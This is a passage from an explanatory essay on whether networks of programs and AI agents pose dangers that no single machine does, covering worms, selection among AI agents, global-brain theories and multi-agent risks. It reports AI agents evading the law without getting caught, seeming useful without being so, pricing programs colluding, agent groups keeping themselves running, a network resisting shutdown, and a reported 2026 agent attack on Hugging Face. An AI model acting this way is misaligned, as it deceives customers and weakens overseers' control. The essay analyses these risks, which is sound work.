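The real worm took longer, though it still infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. If all 75,000 machines had kept up the early pace, together they would have tried 300 million addresses per second. The actual peak, after about three minutes, was 55 million, because the worm's own traffic filled the network. New copies had to share lines with old ones, and some networks shut down under the load.

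Slammer's traffic alone caused flight cancellations and cash machine failures, though the worm contained no instructions to damage anything. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a later article by the same researchers, adds that terminals for entering emergency calls failed in Bellevue, Washington. Most companies that run the Internet's main long-distance lines seem to have kept them working throughout.

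Many operators began blocking the worm's packets within an hour. This relieved the congestion but protected hardly anyone from infection, because by then the worm had reached almost every vulnerable machine. Operators could block the packets without much loss because few important services used the same kind. Moore and colleagues thought that if Slammer had used the packets that carry DNS lookups, blocking them might have done more harm than the worm. But Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, so the people responsible for those 75,000 machines had had plenty of time to prevent the infection.

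The Xerox, Morris and Slammer worms pass the absence test because they all followed fixed instructions and did harm without any autonomous machine. Slammer is the best evidence that a program on the Internet can outrun human control, at least for a few minutes. It is weaker evidence for a danger that nobody causes, because somebody wrote and released the worm.

### Selection among programs that people write

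The Slammer worm did not need to evolve to spread too fast to control, since fast copying requires neither variation nor selection. The evolutionary view adds that self-copying programs will change over time into something their makers did not want. The main objection is that people design and update most malicious code, including most new versions of worms.

Defenders of the evolutionary view can reply that selection among human-made variants is still selection, as with the Code Red worm. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) explained in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* that the first version, seen on 13 July 2001, infected few machines because a bug made its copies keep trying the same lists of addresses. A second version, almost identical but without the bug, appeared six days later and reached nearly every vulnerable server.

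The second version of the Code Red worm stopped spreading at midnight on 19 July, as programmed. But some infected computers had the wrong date, so a few copies stayed active and could restart the outbreak on 1 August. An unrelated worm, Code Red II, then competed with it for the same servers. Code Red II died out after its built-in end date of 1 October, while the older worm kept coming back every month. The worms that became common were those that copied well and had no final end date, and this could happen without anyone intending it.

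This is selection, but it is much less frightening than full evolution. If people write every variant, new ones appear only as fast as people can work, and other people are writing defences at the same time. A comment on the philosopher Maarten Boudry's newsletter describes viruses and worms as a natural experiment that has run since the 1980s. They have had billions of machines to attack, and some change their own code to avoid detection, yet they have not taken over the Internet. Some, such as the Conficker worm, have been very hard to remove despite long effort. Still, the experiment is reassuring mainly about programs that cannot redesign themselves, so it is a poor guide to any that can write better versions of their own code.

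### Forecasts of evolution on the network

In *Darwin among the Machines* (1997), the historian George Dyson presented computing as a continuation of biological evolution, with the network as its habitat. He described how Nils Barricelli used an early computer in Princeton in 1953 to run patterns of numbers that copied themselves and competed for memory. The book shows that the idea of self-copying programs is almost as old as the electronic computer. Because it is a history, it offers little help in judging how fast such programs would evolve, or whether they would do so outside an experiment.

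In 1995 Tom Ray proposed a network-wide nature reserve for digital organisms, in which volunteers would run his program Tierra in the background on computers across the Internet. He hoped that a large and varied environment would produce more complex organisms than a single computer could. The organisms might migrate around the world each day to stay where it was night and more computers were idle. Shoch and Hupp's worms also worked at night, but because people had planned it. Ray's organisms would still be confined to his simulated computers. He thought they needed a reserve, which suggests that he did not expect ordinary software to start evolving in this way by itself.

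The World Economic Forum's *A Tangled Web* (2018), part of its report on global risks, described a gloomier scenario in which "AI weeds", simple algorithms that multiply, slowly choke the Internet. The Forum said that its scenarios were not predictions. Joelle Jenny, a former diplomat who contributed this one, explained in the Forum's *AI weeds* how it might come about. Companies would first use programs that tidy up computer systems. They would then allow these programs to hide from antivirus software, copy themselves, move between machines and, finally, rewrite their own code. A program with these abilities could evolve without malicious intent. Jenny did not expect the weeds to end the world, but she worried about what they might do in air traffic control or medical implants.

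The weakest part of the argument is Jenny's claim that several of these steps are inevitable. A company has an obvious reason to let a program move data, but much less reason to let it hide or make copies that nobody counts. Slammer is also an awkward precedent for a weed, because it slowed its own growth by filling the network and drew so much attention that operators were blocking it within an hour. To last, a weed would have to copy itself slowly enough to escape notice, and it would then do less damage.

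### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks's 2023 argument covers AI systems in general and does not depend on a program escaping. Its first premise is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because companies and armed forces under competitive pressure will adopt and copy whichever systems work best. Its second premise is that natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

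Hendrycks calls a system "selfish" if it behaves in ways that spread its own design at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. He imagines one company that tells its AI agent never to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. An agent that only appears useful may spread just as well as one that is useful. A few careful developers would not solve the problem, because less scrupulous agents would outcompete theirs. People would also have little time to notice, since a generation of AI systems might last minutes.

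Hendrycks's own example of evolution in software is less alarming. Web browsers competed, users abandoned Internet Explorer because it was slow and insecure, and Microsoft eventually built a browser on the same technology as its main rival. Selection gave people better browsers because users could tell a good one from a bad one and were free to switch. The second premise is most plausible where buyers cannot tell whether a system is doing its job, or where the harm falls on other people.

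Boudry and his fellow philosopher Simon Friederich made a related objection in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). They compare the development of AI to the breeding of farm animals, in which breeders can choose docile animals to reproduce. They argue that the more that people with foresight direct the process, the less reason there is to expect it to produce selfish AI, even in a ruthless market. But they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that "go feral", reproducing without human supervision, could be a grave danger.

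Breeding does not guarantee safety, however, because breeders do not always select for docility. In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned about "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute involved in the work, explained that people are likely to select AI systems for greater cognitive ability, which may weaken human control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" settings, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" settings, where selection happens without them. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepted the distinction as equivalent to his own but pointed out that the methods now used to develop leading AI systems are a form of breeding.

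The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. Boudry replied in the same journal that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close the world was to a dangerous kind of evolution. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appealed to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty does not justify delaying affordable protection against serious harm. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, asked for a way to measure when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls. Without such a measure, it is hard to see what evidence would settle the dispute.

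The Internet matters most to the feral case, in which programs copy themselves outside human control. Hendrycks's argument would still apply if a company copied and discarded AI agents only on its own computers. But the Internet could let copies reach computers whose owners never chose to run them, which is why researchers now test whether AI models can copy themselves.

### Selection among AI agents

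AI agents may remove the shortage of variation, because they can write new versions of themselves. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares three ways in which a population of AI systems might improve. Under natural selection alone, progress can be very slow while the better variant is rare. If a variant starts as one in a million and its numbers double relative to the rest every generation, it needs about 20 generations to become half the population. Progress is faster if systems pass on what they have learned, and faster still if they also create and choose new variants themselves, provided that they learn well enough. Systems that create and choose their own variants partly determine how fast they evolve.

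Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested what selection does to AI agents. Each trial had 20 agents that ran on the same AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same hard sum and 100 units of money for submitting any answer. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents had no memory, and nobody told them the rules or whether their answers were right.

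In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer. In another, wrong answers were free, but agents paid one unit for each token, or small piece of text, they wrote. A third version had no money, and the researchers removed two agents at random each round. They ran each version ten times.

| What agents paid for | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
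|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 37%, then 94% | 312, then 443 |
| Tokens | 37%, then 10% | 309, then 160 |
| Nothing | 38%, then 67% | 310, then 383 |

An agent that started with 1,000 units and used 309 tokens per answer would run out in its fifth round. Agents with prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" lasted longer but got most of the sums wrong, because the model calculates better when it writes out its working. The market neither rewarded nor penalized accuracy, but it still selected against it. In eight of the ten trials, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

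The random version makes the result more convincing. Accuracy seemed to rise in that version, though with only ten trials this could have been chance. If rewording the prompts had any effect of its own, it probably made answers longer and better, so selection in the token market was working against that effect.

Selection does not always make agents worse. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which AI agents played a game of giving over ten generations, with the more successful half surviving each time. Agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative and those built on GPT-4o became less so, which means the direction of change depended on the model as well as on the rules.

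The token market supports one important part of Hendrycks's argument, since agents became useless to their customers even though none of them pursued its own interests. Testing every agent at the start would not have prevented this, because the agents that gave the worst answers did not exist yet. But the researchers did all the copying and removing themselves, and the agents never dealt with one another, so the experiment was more like a breeding programme than like programs spreading uncontrolled. A real customer who checked the sums would have stopped paying for silent calculators long before round 25.

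## The view that the network itself could become a mind

Worms and competing agents remain separate programs even when there are millions of them. Other writers have asked whether the network that joins programs and people could become a single thinking system. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways it might happen:

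- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman
- biological improvements to the human mind

Vinge listed computers and networks separately because building an intelligent computer requires first working out what intelligence is, whereas a network's users already supply the intelligence and better links let them do more with it. He thought improving the network would probably be much easier, and that the Internet might lead to superhuman intelligence before anything else did. As modest evidence, he cited the system administrators who solved one another's problems on Usenet, a worldwide set of discussion groups. He thought computer systems would become too complex to keep running without that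 help. Hillis and Joy feared the network because it had become too complex to understand, but Vinge noted that it also connected the people who kept complex systems running.

Vinge later wrote about "group minds" ranging from two members to all of humanity, which he classified by purpose, speed, government and malignancy, among other things. He was mostly optimistic about the largest ones, and took Wikipedia's success as a sign that people who build things could hold off people who wreck them. He was more afraid of a nationalistic group mind in one large country, which might carry policies beyond the control of the government that had encouraged it.

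Wikipedia is intelligent only in the way a good committee is, since people do all the thinking. Proponents of the global brain idea believe that the connections between people can learn too.

### Links that learn

Francis Heylighen, a researcher at the Free University of Brussels, has worked on this idea since the 1990s. In *The Global Brain FAQ*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, he defined the global brain as the intelligent network that all the people on the planet form with their computers and the links between them. Nobody controls it, and its thinking happens in all its parts at once. Heylighen called the term a metaphor in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, but he and his colleague Johan Bollen took their mechanism quite directly from the brain.

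Under a rule named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, the connection between two neurons grows stronger when one fires soon after the other. Heylighen and Bollen applied the rule to web pages:

1. A reader opens one page and, shortly afterwards, another.
2. The system adds weight to the link between the two pages, or creates a link if there was none.
3. Each page shows only the suggested links whose weight is above a minimum, so the ones that few people use eventually disappear. Links that the page's author put there stay.

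This gives the web a memory that improves with use. To make it "think", a program gives a score to pages that interest a user and passes part of that score along each link, in proportion to the link's weight. Suppose page A starts with a score of 1 and links to B with a weight of 0.6 and to C with a weight of 0.3. B links to D with a weight of 0.5, and C links to D with a weight of 0.8. D then scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.54, well above C's 0.3. The program recommends D even though A has no link to it and D may contain none of the user's search words.

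In *The Global Brain*, Heylighen later described a version in which people and devices pass problems and opportunities to one another, and a link grows stronger when someone benefits from what it carried. This change matters because people often click on things that don't benefit them.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who founded the Global Brain Group with Heylighen in 1996, imagined a mind less dependent on people. His "global Web mind" would begin as an AI system running across the networks of tens of thousands of organisations and later merge with human society. In the late 1990s he thought the first stage was perhaps five to twenty years away. He regarded keeping such a mind sane as an engineering problem, but he worried that the most profitable Web mind might not be the sanest. The experiment in which cheap AI agents drove out accurate ones gives that worry some support.

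### Heylighen's hopes and fears

Heylighen (2013), in *Return to Eden?*, expected the global brain to know everything needed to solve people's problems, and to supply any product at negligible cost, within a few decades. He admitted four main dangers along the way:

- cascading failures, which a highly connected network makes easier
- "psychological parasites" that make people lose touch with reality
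- the loss of human abilities through a passive way of life
- a conservative backlash against rapid change

Only the first is a breakdown of the network itself, and the ARPANET and Amazon failures show that such a breakdown can happen without a mind causing it. Heylighen thought that precautions, including a "global immune system", might prevent the worst outcomes. He also expected self-organisation to reduce conflict, because people and devices would keep the connections that helped them and drop the others.

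He was hopeful mainly because people are part of the global brain and so control it together. In his answers for Principia Cybernetica Web, he compared it to a market, which generally supplies what people want but sometimes needs regulation to deal with side effects such as booms and busts. *The Global Superorganism* (Heylighen, 2007) treats the market as part of society's control system. He reasoned that the global brain would cease to exist if everybody stopped using the network.

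But he also expected those who joined to gain such an advantage that everybody else would have to follow. If so, anyone who left alone would be at a disadvantage, and billions of people would have to leave together to switch the network off. A market is hard to leave for the same reason, even when most of its customers dislike its effects.

Heylighen was less worried about freedom. Everyone who uses the network has to accept some common rules, but he compared these to the rule about which side of the road to drive on, which makes it easier to go where you like. He also thought learned links would increase diversity, because they would adapt to each community's tastes and help even the followers of a tiny cult find one another.

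### Schneider's Global Brain Argument

What Heylighen saw as help for minorities can also trap people in their own opinions. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, described how social media services learn what holds a user's attention, often something frightening or something that confirms what the user already believes. Susan Schneider, a philosopher at Florida Atlantic University, built her Global Brain Argument partly on this kind of feedback. It has four premises:

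1. AI keeps improving until at least one system is "hyperintelligent". Such a system is either a superintelligence, which is better than people at everything, or a savant, which far exceeds them in some ways but has serious weaknesses in others.
2. At least one hyperintelligent system is a global brain. It has an integrated presence across the Internet, adapts to changes inside and outside itself, and includes or cooperates with leading apps and search engines.
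3. People become two-way nodes in a global brain, both sending information to it and responding to what it sends back. A camera that only transmits pictures of a beach is a one-way node.
4. If the first three premises are true, these people are part of a global brain.

It follows that they are part of a global brain. Schneider thinks the first premise is already true, because chatbots such as ChatGPT are savants that can write a ten-page paper in seconds but also make things up. She accepts the third premise because anyone who reacts to a social media feed that reacts to them is already a two-way node, even without a brain implant.

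She is unsure of the second premise because a global brain could have abilities that outsiders cannot see. Governments may be secretly combining data from public services with their own, in what she calls shadow megasystems. Even specialists may not be able to tell where a system begins and ends, since one app can belong to several networks at once. When she finished the paper in January 2025, she expected the premise to come true between 2030 and 2035 if current trends continued.

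The third premise depends on the second, because people cannot be nodes in a global brain that does not exist. Schneider shows only that people are already two-way nodes in large online services, which is true but much less surprising.

Her definition of a global brain is also broad, covering both an "autonomous" one, which makes decisions and sets goals that its owners may not be able to predict, and a "leashed in" one, which an organisation controls. Google's services, which Schneider says handle about 92 per cent of search activity, might qualify if they were clever enough and joined together closely enough. The argument could therefore succeed even if the network had no purpose beyond its owner's. A leashed global brain could still be dangerous, since a government could use it to watch everybody, but that danger would come from the government.

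An autonomous global brain is closer to what people usually mean by a network with a mind. Schneider thinks it could arise through weak emergence, in which a whole behaves in ways that are unexpected given the rules governing its parts. She adds that the parts may lose freedom, as cells do when they become part of a body, a more worrying comparison than Heylighen's to the rules of the road. She also fears that AI services from rival companies might combine into megasystems that no company controls. This idea is close to patchwork AGI, in which a group of AI agents has a general intelligence that none of them has alone.

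### Consciousness, intelligence and goals

Talk of a network "waking up" mixes three different claims. A network is conscious if it feels like something to be that network. It is intelligent if it can solve problems. It pursues goals if it acts to bring about some state of the world and tries another way when the first fails.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. A search engine solves problems for its users, apparently without having goals of its own. A honeybee colony keeps its temperature steady, but this doesn't imply that the colony feels warmth. A conscious network with no goals or abilities might suffer during a power cut, which would be a reason to care about it but would not endanger people. Schneider does not claim that a global brain would be conscious, and her warnings do not require it to be.

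Intelligence and goals matter more for danger. An intelligent network without goals would be dangerous in the way that any powerful tool is, whereas one with goals might also resist being switched off. A network with goals would itself be an autonomous machine, so its danger would not count as separate under the absence test. But if such a network could exist and each program and device in it was harmless alone, the danger would count as separate under the safe-parts test, because making the parts safe would not make the whole safe.

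### Could the Internet be conscious?

The neuroscientist Christof Koch argued in 2012 that the Internet might already be conscious. Slate's *Could the Internet Ever “Wake Up”?* gives his rough calculation. Several billion computers with hundreds of millions of transistors each have about 10^18 transistors in total, a thousand times the number of synapses, or connections between neurons, in a human brain. Koch thought that consciousness could arise in any material if the system was complex enough and had the right connections. He was not worried about a conscious Internet. He suggested that it might feel something like pain during a large power failure, though it might have no instinct to survive.

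The number of transistors is a poor guide to consciousness, since a warehouse full of disconnected phones also has many. Koch's proviso about the right connections matters more. He is a leading supporter of integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004. Under IIT, a system's consciousness depends on how much the whole does beyond what its parts do separately, a quantity called Φ (phi).

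If two switches each copy the other's last position, anybody who knows both positions can predict the next two. If you cut the wires and feed each switch random signals instead, its last position doesn't help predict its next one. All the useful information was in the connection, so Φ is above zero. If each switch copies only its own last position, cutting the wires between them loses no information, and Φ is zero.

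IIT gives reasons to doubt that a network that passes messages in packets would score well. Engineers designed packet switching to let many conversations share the same lines without mixing. A video call and a bank transfer may pass through the same router, but the content of one does not affect the other. The router responds mainly to the addresses of the packets it holds and to how busy its lines are. If somebody divided the Internet in two, each half would work much as before, apart from the traffic between them.

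Under the theory, when systems that could be conscious overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is also conscious. Heylighen's global brain includes people, so it could be conscious only if its Φ were higher than that of any of their brains. If it did become conscious, the people in it would apparently stop being conscious as individuals, which makes the idea harder to believe.

None of this is conclusive. Idle lines may still count in IIT, because the theory covers what the parts could do to one another as well as what they are doing. Congestion also lets one conversation affect another. Nobody can settle the question by calculating Φ for the Internet, because that involves comparing ways of dividing the system, and even 50 parts can be divided into two groups in about 563 trillion ways. Many researchers reject IIT altogether. Schneider mentions IIT only as a possible way to measure how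 closely AI services are connected, a use that does not depend on whether the theory is right about consciousness.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett told Slate that the Internet had the right sort of connections to serve as the physical basis for a planetary mind, but that its architecture made consciousness "unlikely in the extreme". A brain's connections are organised for particular purposes, and he thought a network built for different purposes was unlikely to share enough of that organisation. The physicist Sean Carroll accepted that the Internet could have a brain's computing power, but knew of nothing like natural selection that would push it towards consciousness. Their objections are stronger against consciousness than against intelligence, because companies have strong reasons to make their services more intelligent but no reason to make them conscious.

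### The critics of emergent intelligence

Some critics reject the idea that intelligence would appear in the network. The science writer and novelist Damien Broderick (2001), in *Excerpts from The Spike*, denied that the world telephone network would ever "wake up" when it reached some critical density of connections. He thought that adding phones or television channels only produced more of the same. He did think that AI programs on very fast computers might well wake up.

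This is a good reply to arguments based on the number of transistors or connections, but not to Heylighen's argument. He agreed that the network needed new technology to do more than store and send data, and he relied on links that learn. But if the learning programs supply the intelligence, the network is less clearly a separate route to it, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that this route merges with ordinary AI.

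Forecasts that the network will become a mind have a poor record. Broderick described an expectation that people and the Internet together might reach critical mass around 2006 and start to redesign themselves. Goertzel's range of five to twenty years has also passed. In *A Forebrain for the World Mind*, Hillis (2009) wrote that one might expect a world brain with so many transistors and human minds to have some profound thoughts, but he saw little evidence of any. In *Digital Maoism*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2006), who objected to the growing faith in online collectives, called the hive mind "for the most part stupid and boring".

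An essay in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, objects that people adapt to technology they believe is intelligent, and may make themselves stupider so that a program seems smart. It gives the example of people who trusted deeply flawed algorithms in the credit and mortgage industries. If everybody does this, nobody can tell whether an intelligence has appeared in the network or people have lowered their standards. The essay also points out that people uploaded the information that a supposed network mind would seem to produce, and warns that giving the network credit for it makes it easier not to pay them.

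The warning about pay may be right, but a belief can have bad economic effects and still be true. The point about adaptation is more useful because it means people's impressions of the network's cleverness are weak evidence, so a good test has to rely on something else.

### What would count as evidence of a goal

The technology writer Kevin Kelly tried to make the idea testable. In *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism*, he proposed that all the world's connected computers might form a superorganism, a large organism made of smaller ones, like a bee colony. He set out four claims of increasing strength: that people had manufactured such a superorganism, that it was autonomous, that it was also smart, and that it was conscious. Signs of autonomy would include self-repair, self-defence and control of its own goals. He suspected that the network was already autonomous to some degree and was becoming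 smart, but was not conscious.

Kelly's examples have more ordinary explanations. He mentioned distributed attacks by up to a million hijacked computers, but a person controls those computers. He wrote that the cloud of large online services behaves like an animal, seeking cheap energy, clever people and money, but managers at the companies make those decisions. He also discussed a 2002 study of about 300 million packets, whose researchers could not explain where about 5 per cent of the malformed ones came from. He suggested that such a packet could be a signal created by the network itself, but allowed that it might equally come from an undiscovered bug or hacker.

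Kelly's best evidence was that Internet traffic comes in bursts over both short and long periods, which he took as a possible sign of self-government. The network does regulate itself to some extent, since most computers sending data slow down when it is congested. But they do so by following a rule that engineers wrote, much as a thermostat keeps a room at a temperature that someone else chose.

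A stricter test than Kelly's would have four conditions:

- The network keeps returning to a particular state after people disturb it.
- When people block one way of reaching that state, it reaches the state in another way that nobody programmed.
- No company, government, user or single program is trying to bring the state about.
- Somebody predicted the return in advance, so that researchers are not just picking a pattern out of a huge amount of data.

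Suppose the largest social media companies agree to show people less angry material, but six months later people are seeing as much of it as before, through smaller services and private messages. The network's return to its old state by a new route would not show that it had a goal, because many users enjoy angry material and many people make money from it.

The case would be stronger if the anger also came back where users had asked for less of it and every company involved was losing money from it. Even then, a government might be secretly spreading the material. Schneider's point about hidden systems makes this possibility the hardest to rule out, because an investigator who cannot list everyone taking part cannot know that none of them wanted the result.

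## The view that connected AI agents are dangerous in ways no single one is

In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs raised the price of a biology book on Amazon to more than $23 million, which neither seller can have intended. Michael Eisen, a biologist at Berkeley, described this in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. A researcher in his lab wanted a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91.

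Eisen kept reloading the page until he had worked out the pattern. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each round therefore multiplied bordeebook's price by:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

At that rate a price doubles about every three days. Early on, Eisen saw bordeebook asking $3,536,675.57, and eight rounds later, on 18 April, its price was $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook soon followed with $134.97. Starting from those prices, the same two rules would push the price past $23 million again in 51 rounds, or about seven weeks.

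Eisen guessed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. He thought bordeebook probably had no copy and planned to buy one elsewhere if anybody ordered, so it needed a markup. Either rule would have been harmless against a seller with a fixed price. Against a rival charging $100, profnath would have settled at $99.83, or bordeebook at $127.06. Prices spiralled only because both sellers used programs and their two factors multiplied to more than 1. If profnath had undercut its rival by 22 per cent, prices would have fallen instead.

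These programs were too simple to count as autonomous machines, since each just multiplied one number by another. An AI agent that knew roughly what textbooks cost would probably have stopped at a few hundred dollars. The case shows how harmless parts can make a faulty whole, but a fear of AI agents has to be based on failures that smarter participants would not avoid.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

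Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sorted the ways a group of agents can fail. They asked whether people want the agents to cooperate, and whether the agents have the same goals. This gave them three kinds of failure:

- Miscoordination: the agents have the same goal, but their actions clash. Two self-driving cars might both swerve to the same side to avoid a crash.
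- Conflict: the agents' goals differ, and they miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none. Several fishing companies might empty a lake that could have fed them all for years.
- Collusion: the agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for instance by keeping prices high.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and predicting one another, but it could still cause trouble when agents have no time to communicate. In one of their tests, a model trained on American driving rules and another trained on Indian ones failed to clear a path for an emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations.

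Making AI agents more intelligent may worsen conflict and collusion, because those failures come from what the agents are trying to do. An AI assistant could book a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, let its owner choose later, and cancel the rest. This would serve its owner very well, but if everyone had such an assistant, people could no longer rely on finding a table.

The best evidence for collusion comes from German petrol stations, many of which began to use adaptive pricing software in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite a study by Assad and others, who found that the software raised profit margins by 28 per cent in areas with two competing stations and by 9 per cent across all areas with some competition.

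Pricing programs can raise prices together without a secret agreement, as Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) described in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*. One program tries a slightly higher price. Its competitor's program detects the change and learns that matching it earns more than undercutting it. The first program then keeps the higher price because it paid off, and may raise it again.

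Each petrol program did what its owner intended and could not have colluded if it had been the only one of its kind. Each was therefore safe by the definition used here, so the answer to the safe-parts test is no and the danger is separate. It is also modest, since drivers paid more but could still buy petrol.

Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures:

- information asymmetries: an agent has private information, so others cannot tell an honest offer from a bluff
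- network effects: a small change to a few agents or links changes how the whole group behaves
- selection pressures: competition favours unwelcome traits, as in the simulated market that drove out accurate agents
- destabilising dynamics: agents adapt to one another and create feedback loops, much as the booksellers' programs did
- problems of commitment and trust: agents cannot make believable promises, or they stick to a threat after it has stopped making sense
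- emergent agency: the group has abilities or goals that its members lack
- multi-agent security: attackers can divide work among many agents or corrupt the messages between them

People in markets and armies have the same problems. Hammond and colleagues argue that AI makes them more serious because software is easy to copy, acts quickly and can deal with many others at once. They also admit they leave out almost all the benefits of having many agents, including greater robustness, so their list is a poor guide to how often things will go wrong.

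### Errors and changing connections

Errors can build up as agents pass work along a chain. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles. At first the model could answer about 96 per cent of factual questions from the text, but by the eighth rewrite it could answer less than 60 per cent. Each rewrite lost, on average, only about 6 per cent of the remaining correct answers, which an editor checking a single rewrite might well accept.

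The connections between agents can also change. Agents may start to deal mostly with other agents, which answer faster and cost less than people. Hammond and colleagues mention an online forum whose owners added AI bots to improve the discussion, but the bots talked among themselves and sidelined the human members. In a trading network, the same shift could send far more business through one company's agent than anybody had planned. A routine update to that agent might then cut off thousands of others.

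### A thousand agents with one fault

Training a leading AI model is so expensive that few companies do it. Agents with different names and owners may therefore run on the same model, which makes them more likely to fail together.

Suppose 1,000 agents each do one task an hour, and each fails once in 1,000 tasks. If the failures are independent, there is one failure in an average hour and none at all in about 37 per cent of hours. The chance that ten or more agents fail in the same hour is:

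P(10 or more) = 1 − Σ C(1000, k) × 0.001^k × 0.999^(1000−k), for k from 0 to 9

Here k is the number of agents that fail, and C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose them. The probability is about one in nine million, so such an hour would occur roughly once in a thousand years.

Now suppose that all the agents use the same model, and that every failure comes from one fault in it, which the same kind of task triggers in all of them at once. All 1,000 agents then fail together once in 1,000 hours, or about every six weeks. The average is still one failure an hour. Someone testing a single agent for years would measure the same failure rate in both cases, because seeing the difference requires records of many agents at the same moment.

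Even if a shared fault causes only a tenth of each agent's failures, all 1,000 agents fail together about every 14 months.

Using a variety of models makes large failures smaller but more frequent. If the 1,000 agents run in five equal groups on models with unrelated faults, a whole group of 200 fails in about one of every 200 hours. That is five times as often as with a single model, but the failure nearly always affects only a fifth of the agents. Variety therefore helps if customers can turn to the other 800 agents, but makes things worse if losing any 200 is already a disaster.

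Hammond and colleagues recommend using a variety of models and introducing updates gradually. Akman and his co-authors wanted more varied operating systems for much the same reason. But developers train models on overlapping data, and sometimes on text written by other models, so two models from different companies may still share a fault.

### Groups with abilities and goals of their own

The most speculative risk factor Hammond and colleagues describe is emergent agency. They compare it to a termite colony, which can build a mound that no single termite could. One AI system might plan research, another predict the properties of molecules and a third work out how to make them. Together they might design dangerous chemicals that none could design alone.

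A group of agents could also develop goals that no single agent has. Hammond and colleagues follow Daniel Dennett in ascribing a goal to a group if doing so helps to predict its behaviour. They imagine moderation bots on a social network, each with the simple job of increasing activity or filtering out unpopular posts. Together, the bots might steadily shift the users' politics. Agents that depend on one another might also act to keep the group running, even if no single agent tended to preserve itself.

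This standard is much looser than the previous section's four-part test for a network's goals. The bots would meet it even if the political shift were only a side effect of seeking clicks. Such a side effect should disappear when somebody changes the rule that causes it.

Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, let alone one that posed an obvious risk. They wrote this well before July 2026, when, according to the AI-testing organisation METR, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

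### Patchwork AGI

The ability that emerges could be general intelligence itself. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with different skills, before any single agent has it. They cite Eric Drexler's 2019 Comprehensive AI Services model as a forerunner. Drexler argued that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from many services with limited tasks than from one all-purpose agent.

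Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report that none of four agents could have produced alone. Agent A divides up the work. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and agent D writes and runs code to find trends. Agent A then combines the results.

They expect such teams mainly for economic reasons. The strongest model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. This creates demand for specialist models, and for programs that send each task to the right one.

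The agents also need a common way to communicate. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives AI systems a standard way to connect to data and tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) gives agents a standard way to connect to one another. Tomašev and colleagues think such protocols may matter as much as the agents' own skills, much as the Internet Protocol mattered to separately owned networks. If connecting an agent stays difficult, the network will stay sparse and patchwork AGI will come later, if at all. If it becomes almost effortless, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards.

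Patchwork AGI might arrive without anybody noticing. Developers usually test one model at a time, and no single model would have the ability they were testing for. The network's skills might grow slowly as agents joined, or jump when somebody introduced a better orchestrator, a program that divides work among agents. Agents that can find and hire one another may not need an orchestrator. Some members of the network could be people who do narrow jobs for agents that set the overall objective.

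Tomašev and colleagues would try to detect this danger by looking for groups of agents that routinely solve a wide range of problems no member can solve alone, and for clusters of agents that keep exchanging large amounts of data. Both methods require someone to see what the agents of many different companies are doing, and nobody can see that across the open Internet.

The financial report is a weak illustration of the danger because somebody assembled that team and could switch it off. Tomašev and colleagues accept that people who build a modular AGI on purpose can include safeguards, and they worry more about one that nobody planned. They give no comparable step-by-step example of how an unplanned one would arise.

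### Defences in four layers

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to do business inside a controlled market. They propose four layers of defence:

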